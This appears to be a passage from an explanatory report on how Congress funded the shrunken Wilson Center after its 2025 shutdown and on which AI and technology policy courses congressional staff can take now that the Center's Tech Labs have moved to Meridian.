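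As of early December 2026, the Wilson Center has not announced a new AI or cybersecurity lab. The executive order can't be the whole explanation, because the Center revived its fellowship program while the order still applied, and that program is as optional under the law as the Tech Labs were. Practical reasons probably matter more, since the labs' director, name and alumni network are all at Meridian now.

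In autumn 2026, the Wilson Center's fellowship and Meridian's Advanced AI Lab were scheduled to meet on the same day four times. Each required attendance at five of its six sessions for a certificate, so aides could not have earned both certificates unless the sessions were held at different hours.

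## How did Congress and the policy community respond, and who teaches staff about AI now?

Congress did little to stop the Wilson Center's shutdown but refused to end its funding. President Trump requested no money for the Center for fiscal year 2026, and Congress provided $5 million, a third of what the Center had received the year before. The most visible protests came from historians and environmental specialists. Hardly anyone seems to have written about the loss of the technology courses. Congressional staff can still choose among several courses on technology, which differ in subject, sponsor and politics.

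### Little protest from Congress

No hearing on the shutdown, bill about it, or public statement on it by a named member of either party has come to light. Some members may have objected in letters or phone calls that drew no coverage. But the historian Mark Kramer, who had worked with the Center for more than thirty years, saw a "lack of any real congressional pushback", which he called baffling.

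Congress's muted response is a little surprising, because it had rejected a similar cut in 2017 and former members of both parties had led the Center. Hundreds of aides had taken the Center's courses, but aides rarely speak in public under their own names. The Center's Republican president resigned before the order placing staff on leave instead of rallying his former colleagues. The speed of the shutdown probably mattered too, since the offices were empty only three weeks after the executive order.

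### What Congress paid for

The Center gets its public money through the annual Interior and Environment appropriations bill, which covers about three dozen agencies. Congress did not pass a regular bill in time for fiscal year 2025, so the agencies ran at their 2024 funding levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's annual overview, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*. The Center's share for 2025 was $15.0 million.

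The president requested no funding for the Wilson Center for 2026. The House and Senate appropriations committees each recommended $5 million on July 24, 2025, and Congress enacted that amount in January 2026. This cut the center's funding by 66.7 percent, while total funding in the bill fell by 1.9 percent, according to a March 2026 Congressional Research Service report.

The president had also requested no money for several other small bodies in the same bill. How Congress treated them is a rough test of whether it was defending the Wilson Center or only declining to eliminate it. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

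| Body | 2025 enacted | 2026 House committee | 2026 Senate committee | 2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center | 15.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board | 14.4 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| Institute of American Indian and Alaska Native Culture and Arts Development | 13.5 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| National Capital Arts and Cultural Affairs | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
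| Office of Navajo and Hopi Indian Relocation | 1.7 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |

Three of the other four kept all or nearly all of their funding. The Wilson Center took the largest percentage cut of any agency the bill still funded. Congress also kept the national endowments for the arts and the humanities at $207 million each, though Trump wanted to cut each to less than $40 million.

The Senate committee recommended at least level funding for every other body in the table, but it matched the House's low figure for the Wilson Center. The two chambers therefore had no difference to negotiate over the Center's funding.

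The committee did not explain why. The Center's entry in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-46* describes a nonpartisan institution with public and private funding, then recommends $5 million in a single sentence. It does not mention the executive order, STIP or the labs. A few pages earlier, the committee told the relocation office, which it also expected to close, to finish its financial statements and work with the affected tribes on appeals. The committee attached no such conditions to the Wilson Center's wind-down.

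#### How much $5 million buys

Congress most likely wanted a small Wilson Center to survive. In the Center's 2025 request, a federally funded position cost about $180,000 on average. At that rate, the five positions that press reports treated as the legal minimum would cost about $900,000 a year. Congress provided more than five times that amount, enough for about 27 positions if the Center spent it all on staff.

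The figures don't show how Congress wanted the Center to spend the money. Five million dollars could have paid for AI courses, which the Senate committee's report neither required nor discouraged. Congress also could have provided so little without approving of the shutdown. The Center had stopped most of its work by the time the committees met in July 2025, and appropriators may have doubted that it could use $15 million.

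In their summary of the final 2026 bill, House Appropriations Committee Democrats list the Center's $5 million as "$5 million above" the president's request. They don't compare it with 2025 funding, as they do for the arts and humanities endowments. That comparison would have shown a $10 million cut.

The White House budget office did release the money. According to OpenOMB, it first made $2 million available under a stopgap law, and later the full $5 million. The account covers fiscal years 2026 and 2027, so the Center has until the end of September 2027 to commit whatever is left.

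#### The 2027 bill

Trump again requested no funding for fiscal year 2027. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee recommended $4.25 million, a further cut of 15 percent. The committee's Democrats rounded this to $4 million in their summary and this time compared it with the previous year.

The August 2026 edition from the Congressional Research Service lists no Senate committee figure for the Center. That figure matters more than the House's because the other small agencies recovered their money in the Senate in the 2026 bill. During the summer, each chamber passed its own stopgap bill to keep agencies at their 2026 levels after October 1. The House version runs to December 4 and the Senate version to December 11. Either would keep funding the Center at a rate of $5 million a year.

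### The historians' protest and the White House's case

In September 2025, Kramer angrily criticized the closure in a roundtable on the Cold War International History Project in *Passport*, a magazine for historians of American foreign relations. The Center had launched the project in 1991 to collect and translate documents from newly opened communist archives. Kramer called the administration's decision "pointless" and thought there could be no legitimate reason for dismissing the project's director.

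The other contributors described what the project had done for them. In 1993, the project published Hope Harrison's 55-page paper on how East Germany pushed the Soviet Union toward closing the border in Berlin. The paper led to an invitation to a conference, where a publisher from Princeton University Press offered to publish her book. Leopoldo Nuti, an Italian historian, recalled that the project's bulletin gave Western scholars evidence from the other side of the Cold War that they had never expected to see.

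This is good evidence that the project changed a field of history, although it comes from people whose careers the project helped. It has little bearing on whether the Center was useful to Congress. Kramer also overstated his case when he said that no legitimate reason could exist for closing the Center. Saving public money is a legitimate reason, even if the saving is small and the institute is good.

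Energy and environment specialists were also shocked. Bravender reported a week after the leave order that they had long seen the Center as a nonpartisan place that developed people and ideas.

None of these reactions appears to mention STIP or the Tech Labs. Most of the published response concerned history, foreign policy and the environment, fields where the Center had decades of fellows who write for a living. The labs' graduates were mostly government employees, and there was less to protest because the labs reappeared at Meridian after six months.

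#### Were the jobs "fake"?

White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly criticized the Center, telling the Daily Caller News Foundation that Washington did not need another think tank to create "fake jobs for fake 'experts'" who had no other employable skills, especially at taxpayers' expense.

Meridian, New York University and the Carnegie Corporation all took on or funded people and programs that had left the Center, which is evidence against the White House's claim that their expertise was fake. These are only the best-known cases, and some less prominent colleagues may have struggled to find work.

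The same cases support Kelly's argument about money. If other institutions will house the Center's programs and private donors will fund them, taxpayers may not need to. The labs are an especially good example, since private foundations paid to create them and no federal money is known to support them now.

Defenders of the Center can reply that private donors fund only what they like. Most gifts to the Center were tied to particular programs, while the appropriation paid for much of its shared operations, including general staff that a small program like STIP could draw on. No other institution is known to have taken over STIP's research, as happened with its labs. It is fair to ask whether that research was worth public money, but neither Kelly nor the historians tried to answer that question.

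### Courses for congressional staff now

Kelly's complaint about "yet another" think tank is partly fair when it comes to teaching, because aides can choose from several technology courses besides Meridian's. Some are a lot like the Tech Labs. The table compares three of these courses with the Wilson Center's basic AI Lab as it ran in 2024.

| Course | Classroom time | Main subject | Stated viewpoint | Named funder |
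|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson Center AI Lab, 2024 | 12 hours over six weeks | AI basics, national security, China | Nonpartisan | Open Philanthropy |
| Atlantic Council program, fall 2025 | 15 hours over six weeks, including lunch | Cybersecurity and digital policy | Nonpartisan | Craig Newmark Philanthropies |
| R Street Institute fellowship, summer 2026 | 12 hours over six weeks, including receptions | AI policy | Nonpartisan, "market-oriented" | None |
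| McCourt School of Public Policy fellowship, spring 2026 | About 15 hours over six weeks | How technology affects whether policies work | None | None |

None of the three organizers presents its course as a successor to the Tech Labs.

The Congressional Cyber and Digital Policy Program at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank on international affairs, is the closest match in format to the old Cybersecurity Lab. It accepts only full-time congressional staff, while Meridian does not appear to offer classes reserved for Congress. The program scheduled its classes in a House office building on Friday afternoons. Scholars, council researchers and industry experts teach how the internet and software work, how offensive hacking tools spread, and what companies want from government. Participants receive four to eight readings before each session, and those who attend four of the six sessions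 join an alumni network. AI is not among the topics the council lists, though it could come up under several of them.

The nearest equivalent for AI itself is the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, which was in its second year in 2026. R Street is a think tank that favors free markets. The fellowship's sample syllabus starts with an introduction to AI, then covers regulation, cybersecurity and national security, elections and free speech, energy, and public health. It has no hands-on workshop like the AI Lab's and no separate session on China.

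R Street is open about its viewpoint. Participants discuss its research, and recurring themes include the benefits of competition and "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers". Aides can weigh such a course more easily than one whose organizers don't state their views. But the course is about R Street's views on AI policy, and one evening covers the basics of the technology.

Georgetown University's McCourt School of Public Policy offers a Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship, based on the idea that even laws on nontechnical subjects depend on computer systems to succeed. Staff study cases in which technology helped or ruined a policy and learn to write legislation that agencies can carry out. The fellowship is not an AI course, but it may be more useful than a lecture on neural networks to an aide working on, say, unemployment benefits.

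*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes two further options. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI) holds a boot camp for congressional staff each year.

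Other programs bring in people who already know the technology. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Many people interviewed for the Hewlett Foundation's 2016 review favored this approach.

### Why it matters who pays

Aides have good reasons to want such courses. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Transformer that congressional staff come to him saying that their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given no other direction. Aides also have to read and assess long proposals, such as the draft framework for the most capable AI models that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026, which ran to nearly 270 pages.

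AI companies readily sponsor briefings for staff who lack technical knowledge, and these briefings tend to favor the companies' interests. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying in 2025, more than Congress gave the Wilson Center for the next fiscal year. Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, though not all of that concerned AI. Hammond's example was the chipmaker Nvidia, which employs many chip experts and whose revenue depends on the rules for selling chips.

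Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that legislators need a broker who can help them see "what they're not being told", because a company can give an accurate briefing and still leave out facts that hurt it. An aide who has taken one short course may not spot the omission alone, but may know whom to call. The course's organizer largely determines which contacts the aide has, because it picks the speakers and the classmates.

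Nonprofit sponsors have views of their own, and Open Philanthropy was concerned about advanced AI. The Center could offer a course with some independence from its funder because the Center's own staff ran it, under a charter from Congress and a board that included cabinet officials. R Street teaches its own positions, and the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship has "conservative" in its name. An aide could get a balanced education by taking several such courses, but few aides have twelve free hours for each.

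Kosar thought privately funded fellowships did more good than harm, especially when they persuaded technical people to stay in government. But he asked why Congress should borrow expertise from the technology industry when it could hire its own. Congress already has some in-house expertise at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for it. The office set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar called the team "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for the old Office of Technology Assessment.

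Hammond's colleague Zach Graves estimates that rebuilding that office would now cost close to $100 million a year. Open Philanthropy's main grant for the AI Lab was about $1 million a year, roughly a hundredth of that. The comparison is imperfect, since the old office wrote studies and the lab taught classes, but it helps explain why outside groups keep offering courses, which let a foundation or think tank decide what the aides who attend hear about AI.
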